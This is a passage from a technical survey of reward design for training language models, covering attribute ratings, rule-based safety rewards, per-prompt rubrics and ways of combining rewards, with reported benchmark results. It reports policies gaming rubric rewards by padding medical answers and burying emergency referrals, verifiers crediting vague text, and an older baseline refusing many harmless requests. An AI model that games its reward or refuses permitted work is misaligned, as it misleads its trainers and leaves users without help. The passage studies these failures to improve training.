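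| Principle | Model given the principle | One overall score |
|---|---|---|
| No repetition | 100% | 89.7% |
| Clarity | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Relevance | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Accuracy | 89.4% | 91.5% |
| All pairs | 91.6% | 89.5% |

The overall difference amounts to about ten pairs. In most of this benchmark, the answer that satisfies the principle also seems to be the better answer generally, so a model with a strong halo could do well. A harder test would use pairs where the two conflict, such as a concise wrong answer and a rambling correct one, and ask which is more concise. (MRMBench, another benchmark, looks for separate qualities in a reward model's internal representations.)

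Naming the principle helped more on JudgeBench, which mostly tests whether a reward model prefers the correct answer. The model scored 76.3% when the evaluators chose a suitable principle for each category of question, and 70.9% when the principle was always "accuracy of information". A model trained only to judge helpfulness scored 71.4%. So most of the gain came from choosing a principle for each category, and training on many principles made little difference without that.

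The team also used this kind of reward to train Qwen3-32B with GRPO. The model's score on Arena Hard v2, a newer version of the Arena-Hard test, rose from 44.0% to 55.6%, compared with 47.5% when a Bradley-Terry model supplied the reward. The comparison doesn't show how much the principles contributed, because the principle-based reward model also reasoned in writing before each verdict, which the Bradley-Terry model did not do.

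### Training on comparisons and ratings together

Comparisons are much easier to collect than careful attribute ratings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one reward model on both, so that each kind of data can make up for the weakness of the other. The language model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, f(x, y). One output layer, w, converts this representation into an overall score, and another, W, converts it into attribute ratings. The two datasets need not share any prompts or answers. The loss adds a term for each:

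loss = −log σ( w·f(x, A) − w·f(x, B) ) + ‖ W·f(x′, y′) − ratings ‖²

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, where A is the preferred answer, B is the rejected one and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The second is the squared error on a rated answer y′ to a prompt x′.

Comparisons and ratings can each improve a representation that is shared between them. A model trained only on comparisons may learn a shortcut, such as preferring long answers. Training it on ratings too makes this shortcut less likely, because the representation has to distinguish correctness from verbosity to predict each separately. Plentiful comparisons, in turn, teach the representation to separate good answers from bad ones. There may be too few ratings to teach this on their own.

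Zhang and colleagues also prove that, once training has converged, every answer satisfies:

average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε

The constants c and ε depend on the data, and c is never negative, so a high overall score guarantees some minimum average across the attributes. The proof assumes that the attribute ratings, taken together, correlate positively with overall preference. That is reasonable for HelpSteer2, but the theorem would hold even if all the ratings reflected one general impression, so it can't show that the attributes are distinct. The guarantee also covers only the average, so correctness could fall while coherence rises.

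#### The test on unfamiliar prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested for reward hacking under harder conditions than usual. They trained reward models on one collection of comparisons, plus HelpSteer2 ratings, then optimised a policy on prompts from a second collection. They used both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, with n up to 405. To measure whether the answers had really improved, they used a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on preferences from the second collection.

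With Gemma 2B as both the policy and the base for the reward models, the jointly trained model did best. The separate model's scores for the policy's answers rose along with its own. A method that corrects only for length failed under PPO, where the separate model's scores fell. In best-of-n sampling, averaging the scores of an overall model and an attribute model trained separately did worse than using the overall model alone, because the attribute model was weak. With the stronger Mistral 7B as the base, ordinary reward models showed no clear sign of reward hacking, but joint training still gave better results.

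The separate model gives a single preference score, so these results concern overall quality. They don't show that training improved each attribute or that the attribute scores stayed accurate as the policy changed.

#### How much comes from joint training?

On RewardBench, joint training improved both kinds of output. These results use 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings:

| Base model | Score used | Trained on one kind of data | Trained jointly |
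|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Overall score | 64.2% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2B | Average of attributes | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Average of attributes | 66.0% | 79.9% |

These gains are large, but the jointly trained models were also trained on more data. The attribute-only model was trained without the 40,000 comparisons, and the overall-score model without the ratings. A fairer control would be an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the original comparisons plus extra ones derived from the ratings.

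The way the model combines attributes also affects its accuracy. A plain average gives verbosity the same weight as correctness, although verbosity is almost useless for predicting helpfulness. When Zhang and colleagues added an ArmoRM-style gate to the Mistral model, its accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.0%, slightly above the 88.8% of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 alone. An 8-billion-parameter version reached 90.4%, equal to the score they list for ArmoRM, whose rating outputs were trained on about 585,000 samples, compared with 20,000 for this version.

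*HelpSteer2-Preference* tests more cleanly whether comparisons and ratings complement each other, because its annotators gave both kinds of label to the same answers. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons contain information that a five-level rating loses. A reward model trained on helpfulness ratings and then on comparisons scored 93.7% on RewardBench, compared with 93.0% for ratings alone and 92.7% for comparisons alone. This small gain supports combining the two kinds of label, but it isn't evidence for scoring several qualities, because the ratings used covered only helpfulness.

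### Fixed rules for safety

A developer with a written safety policy can score a model's answers directly against each of its requirements. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). The policy specifies whether the model should comply with a request or refuse it, and how. The researchers broke these instructions into propositions that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a brief apology" or "judges the user". A language model grades each answer by estimating the probability that each proposition is true. Wang and colleagues point out that systems of this kind use a small, fixed set of about ten principles.

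The total reward is the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model plus a weighted sum of these probabilities. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on synthetic answers whose correct ranking they knew. For a harmful request, a polite refusal should outrank a refusal that lectures the user, and both should outrank an answer that complies. There are only a few weights, so fitting them takes little data and a developer can inspect them. If the policy changes, the developer can rewrite a proposition and refit the weights instead of collecting new human labels.

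A safety reward can fail by allowing unsafe answers or by encouraging needless refusals. Mu and colleagues combined the rates of avoiding each failure into an F1 score, which is high only if both rates are high. The rule-based model scored 97.1. A baseline trained on human feedback scored 91.7, mainly because it refused too many harmless requests.

Propositions such as "contains an apology" are easier to keep distinct than broad attributes. A developer can add one sentence that scolds the user to a good refusal, then check that only the score for the proposition about judging the user changes. A terrible answer can also contain an apology, so the grader has less reason to rely on its general impression of the answer.

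#### Entropy and the weight of a rule

Broader safety rules, such as respect for privacy or avoidance of discrimination, call for more judgement. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, studied ten of them. Llama 3 70B rated about 70,000 pairs of answers on every rule, and the team checked how often each rule gave the higher rating to the answer that people preferred. They also computed the entropy of each rule's ratings:

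H = −Σ p(z) · log p(z)

Here p(z) is the share of answers that received rating z. A rule that gives 90% of answers one rating and 10% another has an entropy of 0.33. Ratings spread evenly over five values have an entropy of 1.61. Among the ten rules, those with higher entropy tended to have lower accuracy, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 on the two source datasets and −0.93 on the combined data.

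*ENCORE* turns this pattern into weights without any further training:

wₖ = exp(−Hₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−Hⱼ/τ)

With the default τ of 2, the low-entropy rule above would get 1.9 times the weight of the high-entropy one. The team reports that weighting rules this way worked better on RewardBench's safety tasks than weighting them equally or randomly.

Low entropy doesn't make a rule informative, however. A rule that gives every answer the same rating has zero entropy and would receive the largest possible weight, even though it can't separate any two answers. A rule that correctly sorts answers into equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones has an entropy of 0.69, so it would receive less weight. Li and colleagues suggest that high-entropy ratings resemble random guessing, and they prove that preference training gives almost no weight to a rule whose ratings are unrelated to which answer is better. But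 that result holds for such a rule at any entropy. The correlation is a useful observation about ten rules and the models that rated them, and developers should recheck it before applying it to other rules.

The accuracy measure also favours rules that reflect a general impression, because it is based on agreement with people's overall preference. A privacy rule could assess privacy correctly every time and still score poorly, because most pairs of responses differ in other ways. To check whether a rule measures the intended quality, a developer needs labels for that quality.

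### Criteria written for each prompt

Fixed rules can't capture what a good answer to a particular question should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a separate rubric for each medical or scientific question, using a reference answer as a guide. They then trained the policy on the rubric scores with GRPO. On HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, they reported relative gains of up to about 30% over training on a single overall rating that a model gave each answer.

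*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) uses checklists to score answers to ordinary instructions. A language model reads an instruction and several answers of varying quality, then lists the ways an answer could fail. Another model scores each item, aided by a program when the item can be checked exactly, such as by counting a required word. The weighted scores are used to choose pairs of answers for DPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on all five benchmarks in the study, including gains of 4 points on FollowBench and 6 on InFoBench, which both test instruction following.

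#### The rubric reward

The usual reward is a normalised weighted sum. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, write it in a form that also handles negative criteria, which describe things an answer should not do:

R = ( Σₖ wₖ·mₖ − B ) / ( Σₖ wₖ − B )

Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, and mₖ is 1 if the answer fulfils it and 0 if not. An answer fulfils a negative criterion by avoiding the fault it describes. B is the total weight of the negative criteria, and it is subtracted so that an answer gets no credit merely for avoiding faults.

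Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. A rubric might have four criteria:

1. Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding (weight 5).
2. Advises checking with a doctor or pharmacist (weight 3).
3. Mentions paracetamol as the usual alternative (weight 2).
4. Negative: tells the person to stop taking warfarin (weight 5).

The weights sum to 15 and B is 5, so the denominator is 10.

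| Answer | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meets 1 and 3, avoids the fault | (5 + 2 + 5 − 5) / 10 | 0.7 |
| Meets 1 and 3, but says to stop warfarin | (5 + 2 − 5) / 10 | 0.2 |
| Meets 2 only, avoids the fault | (3 + 5 − 5) / 10 | 0.3 |
| Meets 1, 2 and 3, but says to stop warfarin | (5 + 3 + 2 − 5) / 10 | 0.5 |
| Blank | (5 − 5) / 10 | 0 |

If B were not subtracted, the blank answer would score 5/15, or 0.33. More seriously, the answer that meets every positive criterion but gives dangerous advice scores higher under this formula than the short, harmless one. A larger negative weight reduces this problem, and some systems cancel the whole reward after a safety failure. Fan and Yoon sort criteria into nice-to-have, should-have, must-have and contraindication, and give contraindications the most weight.

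#### Who writes and checks the criteria

Experts write the most trustworthy rubrics, especially in medicine, but they can't write one for every training prompt. Language models can, and *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* describes several ways to improve their drafts. Developers can supply expert guidelines or retrieved facts, give the model good and bad answers to compare, or filter out criteria that don't distinguish between answers. Even so, a model that lacks information about an interaction between two drugs probably won't write a criterion for it.

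During training, a verifier, usually another language model, has to check every answer against every criterion. Even when the criteria are listed separately, it may mark most of them as met based on a general impression of the answer.

Fan and Yoon tested this by deletion. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 remove everything a given criterion required, while leaving the general statements in place. As a control, it removed general statements and left the required content. The table shows how often each verifier still gave credit for the criterion:

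| Verifier | Required content removed | General statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If the verifiers had credited only the required content, the middle column would be close to zero. The edits may have left traces of that content, and some criteria were vague enough that a lenient reader could accept a general statement. Still, this is the most direct evidence on distinctness for any of the four designs, and it suggests that many rubric scores depend only weakly on the content their criteria specify. The same deletion test would work for attribute ratings and safety rules.

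#### Revising a rubric during training

Most developers fix the rubrics before training starts. This takes few resources and keeps rewards from early and late in training comparable. But as the policy changes, it can develop faults that the rubric's author didn't foresee, or learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without fulfilling its purpose. In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived, yet the verifier gave credit to an answer that only said guidelines differ between regions. Wording the criterion as "asks for the patient's location" rather than "considers the patient's location" makes this mistake less likely.

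*MetaRubric* revises its rubrics between stages of training. A model proposes clearer wording based on the policy's recent answers. The system accepts the new wording only if it brings the verifier's judgements closer to reference judgements on separate cases and a review finds that the requirement is the same. Without these checks, the rubric could drift towards whatever the policy already does. The system also gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that stop optional criteria from outweighing essential ones.

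On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the full method was 6 to 20 points more accurate than GRPO with an unrevised rubric, depending on the model. On the harder part of HealthBench, it scored about 3 points higher. The method also changed how the verifier gives credit and added a reward based on multiple-choice questions, so these gains can't be attributed to the revisions alone.

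## Combining several rewards into one training signal

A rubric or reward model may score each quality well, but the training algorithm still needs one number for each update. Aggregation, the rule that combines the scores into that number, determines which failings an answer can offset with other merits. In the warfarin example, every individual verdict was right, but the weighted sum still ranked a thorough answer with dangerous advice above a short, safe one.

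### Two answers under five rules

Suppose two reward models score those answers from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s). The thorough but dangerous answer gets h = 0.9 and s = 0.1, and the short answer gets h = 0.3 and s = 0.9. One of the rules below replaces the safety score with a cost, c = 0.5 − s, which is positive for an unsafe answer and negative for a safe one.

| Rule | Formula | Thorough but dangerous | Short and safe |
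|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.6h + 0.4s | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Threshold switch | s if s < 0.15, otherwise h | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Product | h · s | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Constraint, multiplier λ = 0.5 | h − λc | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Constraint, multiplier λ = 1 | h − λc | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Conjunction | 1 if h and s are both at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum ranks the dangerous answer above the short one whenever helpfulness has more than 57% of the weight. A heavier weight on safety would reverse this ranking, but a large enough gain in helpfulness would still outweigh a small enough loss of safety. The conjunction never rewards the dangerous answer, but it also gives the short one zero, so a GRPO group made up of such answers would provide no training signal.

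### Llama 2's threshold switch

To train the chat versions of Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta scored safety and helpfulness with separate reward models and used one of the two scores as the reward for each answer. It used the safety score if that score was below 0.15 or if it had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe answers. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

On an untagged prompt, the safety score doesn't affect the reward once it is above the threshold. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, and 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16. A small error by the safety model near the threshold can therefore change the reward more than sixfold. Tagging the riskiest prompts reduces this problem, but only for risks that are visible in the prompt.

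### OpenAI's product

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, multiplies the two scores (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). Earlier models had learned to comply or refuse based on a prompt's apparent intent. For example, o3 gave full specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic material when the request read like an engineering calculation, but refused to give them when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

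The new reward depends on the answer:

r = h · s

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score is 1 for an answer that follows the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative, so a model can still earn a reward when it can't do what the user asked.

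When the reward is the product of a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, extra helpfulness raises the reward more in a safer answer. Raising h by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward if s is 0.9, but only 0.01 if s is 0.1. High helpfulness can still offset a moderate safety failing. An answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5 gets 0.45, more than the 0.40 for a perfectly safe answer with h = 0.4. Only a safety score of exactly 0 makes the reward 0 however helpful the answer is, so the results depend heavily on how the safety model scores borderline answers.

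To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the models' answers on 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers. Reviewers found its answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the other model's in 30%.

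An automatic grader also scored the safe-completion model more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on malicious prompts, on a scale from 1 to 4. A flat refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale, so much of this gain probably comes from refusals that now include an explanation or an alternative. The grader rated the model's responses to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour as slightly less safe. The model was also trained on different SFT examples, which taught it to choose between a direct answer, a restricted answer and a refusal with alternatives, so the experiment supports the whole method but doesn't show how much the product of the rewards contributed.

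### Safe RLHF and the average cost

A developer may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than to choose a weight for safety. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, turn safety into a constraint. Crowdworkers rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and they label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model C, with the safety labels fixing its zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. The aim is then to

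maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where d adjusts how strict the limit is. To solve this, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier λ, which sets the price of a unit of cost:

minimise over the policy, maximise over λ ≥ 0: −E[R] + λ · (E[C] + d)

Training alternates between updating the policy to increase R − λC and adjusting λ, which rises if the average cost is above the limit and falls if it is below. The objective is always a weighted sum, but the weight changes during training. In the table, the dangerous answer scores highest until λ passes 0.75. Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, in three rounds. They report that human evaluators found the resulting model more helpful and less harmful.

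They originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0. Because RL can't easily enforce this, they constrained the average cost instead, so safe answers can make up for unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another +5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second answer is unsafe. The costs in the warfarin example are +0.4 and −0.4, so a policy that gave the dangerous answer half the time would also meet a limit of 0.

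Peng and colleagues replace C with max(C, 0) in the penalty, so only unsafe answers, where C is positive, add to it. Extra caution on one prompt can then no longer offset an unsafe answer on another. They tested both the average constraint and the new penalty on a model that already met the average limit even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make the model safer, while training with the new penalty reduced the number of unsafe answers.

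Meeting the limit during training also doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of this. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the 2025 paper's method aims to meet the limit with high probability. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

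### GRPO and GDPO

The training algorithm can partly undo a developer's rule for combining rewards. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total rewards, which removes information about how far apart they were. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, such as correctness and format. The paper's alternative method, also called GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results.

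| Total rewards of the two answers | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

(These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the version in the earlier GRPO example.)

Under GRPO, an answer that passes both tests gets no more credit than one that passes a single test. Under GDPO, each passed test adds 0.71 to the answer's advantage, so passing both earns twice as much credit as passing one. GDPO then rescales all the advantages in a training batch by the same factor, which stops them from growing as developers add rewards but keeps the difference between passing one test and passing both.

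GDPO doesn't recover every distinction that GRPO loses. Suppose the first two of three answers pass only the format test and the third passes only the correctness test. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO's advantages are +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15 for format and the opposite for correctness, so with equal weights they cancel when the algorithm adds them, although Liu and colleagues present this as a case that GDPO distinguishes.

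#### Results on tools and mathematics

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, averaging results over five runs. The model's accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and it produced the right format 76.3% of the time with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation should also make a total reward of 2 count for more than a total reward of 1, but the model trained that way never produced the right format.

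The reward scales may explain part of GDPO's lead here. Correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, so correctness could dominate the sum. GDPO normalises each reward separately, which puts them on the same scale. Different scales can't explain the mathematics results, where the model earned one pass-or-fail reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The share of its answers that exceeded the length limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO.

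#### When one reward is easier to earn

With either algorithm, the model learned within about 100 steps to write short answers, and its accuracy dropped at first. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. A policy can easily get nearly all of the length reward, so it learns to do that first, even when the reward is fairly small.

A gate worked better. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, so a short wrong answer earned nothing. The table shows AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model:

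| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ungated | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ungated | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate restored accuracy but led to more long answers. It also made the weights work as intended, since lowering the weight of the gated length reward steadily increased the share of long answers.

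### Sending each reward to its own tokens

GDPO still gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a database query is in the right format but returns the wrong result, the positive advantage for format and the negative advantage for correctness can cancel across the whole answer, even though the first concerns the format markers and the second concerns a mistake in the query. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* with a method called MRTPO.

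1. The algorithm computes a separate advantage for each reward, as in GDPO.
2. It writes out what each verifier checks against, such as the required format, the reference query or the database's error message.
3. It runs the finished answer through the policy with all of this information added to the prompt, then again with one verifier's information left out.
4. At each token, it measures how far the two sets of next-token probabilities differ. A large difference suggests that the token matters to the omitted verifier.
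5. It gives those tokens a larger share of that verifier's advantage.

For reward k and token t, the weight is:

w(k, t) = (1 − β) + β · q(k, t) / q̄(k)

Here q is the difference from step 4, q̄ is its average over the answer, and β is 0.5 in the main experiments. The weights average 1, so the method redistributes credit within an answer without changing the total.

Suppose a query should select values above 30 but uses "at least" instead of "more than". Its advantage is +1 for format and −1 for the result, so under GDPO every token gets 0. Under MRTPO, if the faulty operator is four times as relevant to the result as the average token and irrelevant to the format, its weights are 2.5 and 0.5. Its advantage is then −2.5 + 0.5 = −2. By the same arithmetic, a format marker gets +2. (The full method also caps and rescales these values.)

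Zhai and colleagues averaged the results below over three to five training runs:

| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 65.4% | 67.3% | 68.6% |
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Following instructions, Qwen3-4B | 61.1% | 61.4% | 62.5% |
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 56.7% | 57.4% |

The gains were small but consistent, with a few exceptions on individual benchmarks. In tool calling, the final scores were close to GDPO's, but the model learned much faster. After ten steps, the smaller model used the required format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% for GDPO.

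Shuffling the weights among an answer's tokens reduced the 7B query model's accuracy from 73.2% to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO's. Using one shared set of weights for all the rewards reduced it to 72.6%. It therefore seems to matter both which tokens get credit and that each reward has its own weights, though separate weights add only 0.6 points. The extra passes through the policy made each training step 10% to 20% slower.

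MRTPO needs a reward whose basis the developer can write down and whose presence changes the policy's predictions, which rules out a length limit. Zhai and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 7 billion parameters and only with rewards that programs can check, so it's unclear whether it would work for rubric criteria that a language model judges.

### ProRubric and the cost of adding up criteria

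Better credit assignment doesn't help if the combined reward favours the wrong answers. The most detailed test of this problem is *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which compares ways of aggregating medical rubrics. The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on checklists that typically had 20 to 30 criteria, using the normalised weighted sum as the reward. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Coverage is the score on each question's own detailed criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

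Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came early. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness went from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. (Mahmoud and colleagues had seen a similar reversal earlier in 2026 but blamed incomplete rubrics.)

When given the test prompt "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is to avoid burying the referral in a long answer. In another case, the model wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising a call to 911.

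#### Grouping the criteria

A weighted sum gives the same reward for meeting an easy criterion as for meeting a hard one of equal weight. A model can easily add a reminder to drink water, but deciding correctly whether someone needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that it may lack. The policy can therefore gain more reward by adding reminders than by improving its decisions.

ProRubric, the study's alternative, sorts each checklist into two to five groups before training. A group earns the combined weight of its criteria only if the answer meets all of them. Each group also has a failure clause, which describes something that voids the group regardless of what else the answer contains.

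For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups, which covered recognising the emergency, explaining the possible causes, describing the likely tests and communicating clearly. The emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent, so a good description of whiplash can't restore that group's points.

Grouping changes how much reward the policy gains by meeting a criterion. Suppose a group has three criteria that are met independently, each with a weight of 1. If the policy meets each of the other two half the time, meeting the third adds 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to the expected total before normalisation. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, meeting the third adds 2.43. Under a weighted sum, meeting the third always adds 1. ProRubric therefore gives more reward for finishing a nearly complete group and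 little for isolated facts. It raised coverage to 35.0 and appropriateness to 36.8.

#### Scoring edits before training

The team could see much of the problem without training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded how each reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without explaining it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
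| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The weighted sum rewards adding a name to an answer and barely changes when the answer includes a needless test. ProRubric corrects much of this, but its penalty for deleting the key advice is still only about twice the score change from a harmless paraphrase. Developers could run the same check on any rubric reward before spending money on training.

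#### Is aggregation the cause?

The longer answers, the verifier or the training data might have caused the fall instead. The team tested these explanations by changing one part of the training at a time, with three runs for each version:

| Version | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
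| Weighted sum, critical criteria count more | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness, although the trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's.

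**KL penalty.** A strong KL penalty (β = 0.04) raised the weighted-sum model's appropriateness to 49.3, but its coverage was only 28.4, so the model had learned little. At β = 0.01, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. A moderate penalty and a better aggregation rule may work well together.

With another language model, GPT-5.6-luna, as the judge, scores were much lower, but the trained models ranked in nearly the same order. Scores from a model in the same family as the training verifier also showed a fall, though a smaller one. On a HealthBench set with physicians' labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65).

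The team also used SFT to train a model on example answers, each selected with a rubric as the best of six. This model scored 66.3 for appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and about the same as ProRubric for coverage. But at the 8B size, its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell by 12 points, while the ProRubric model's rose by 7. The example answers and domain mix also differed from the RL runs, so this isn't a clean comparison of SFT with RL. Still, it shows that rubrics can help select good answers even when maximising their weighted sum does harm.

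The pattern supports aggregation as a major cause of the loss in medicine. Keeping the criteria word for word and only grouping them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. But the results don't show that a strict conjunction is the best rule, since partial credit worked equally well and hard gates have made long-form answers worse in other work. A single score from 1 to 10, which the verifier gave after reading the whole checklist, also matched ProRubric, so a holistic reward beat the sum of separate verdicts in this case. Putting all the criteria in one group gave similar appropriateness but lower coverage, probably because the rewards were identical within about two-thirds of the GRPO groups, so the model learned nothing from them.

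#### Where the judges disagreed

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also compared answers without seeing any rubric. The table shows how often each preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum, leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
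| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the trained model's answers were more complete but less focused. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, seems to have given more weight to completeness when it compared whole answers. When it checked repetition and unnecessary material separately, almost none of the trained model's answers passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. Whether training improved the science answers depends on how much a reader minds the extra material.

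Results on science tasks also limit the case for grouping criteria. Science criteria often require a derivation, so merely mentioning an item gets no credit. Appropriateness, measured with a separate set of general criteria, still fell by 11.2 points because the reward gave credit for correct but unrequested material. Grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. On writing tasks, appropriateness rose under every rule, but the study doesn't establish why.

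#### Still below the untrained model

ProRubric scored 36.8 on appropriateness, far below the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model wasn't better in every respect, because its short, cautious answers left out much of what the detailed rubrics required. But training did reduce a quality that physicians consider important. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's medical answers to the untrained model's in about two-thirds of decided comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

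The remaining loss may plausibly come from the reward itself. ProRubric requires the criteria within a group to be met together but still adds up the groups, so longer answers that cover more material can still earn more points. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Adding a fixed criterion that the answer address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking raised appropriateness to 43.1 without lowering coverage. That criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria measure, so some of the gain may come from training on something very similar to the test.

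## Rewards for factual accuracy and for admitting ignorance

A reward that adds up the criteria an answer meets teaches the policy to write more, and each extra statement may be false. Rewards for factual accuracy teach it to write less, because a policy that says nothing makes no errors. The trade-off is simplest for short answers, where the policy can only give an answer or admit that it doesn't know.

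### When guessing pays

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being right. The right-or-wrong reward behind the hallucination tax favours guessing however small p is, because errors and abstentions both score 0. Scoring both at −1 still favours guessing, because the expected reward for a guess is then 2p − 1, which is more than −1.

The reward has to treat an abstention better than an error. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, the expected rewards are:

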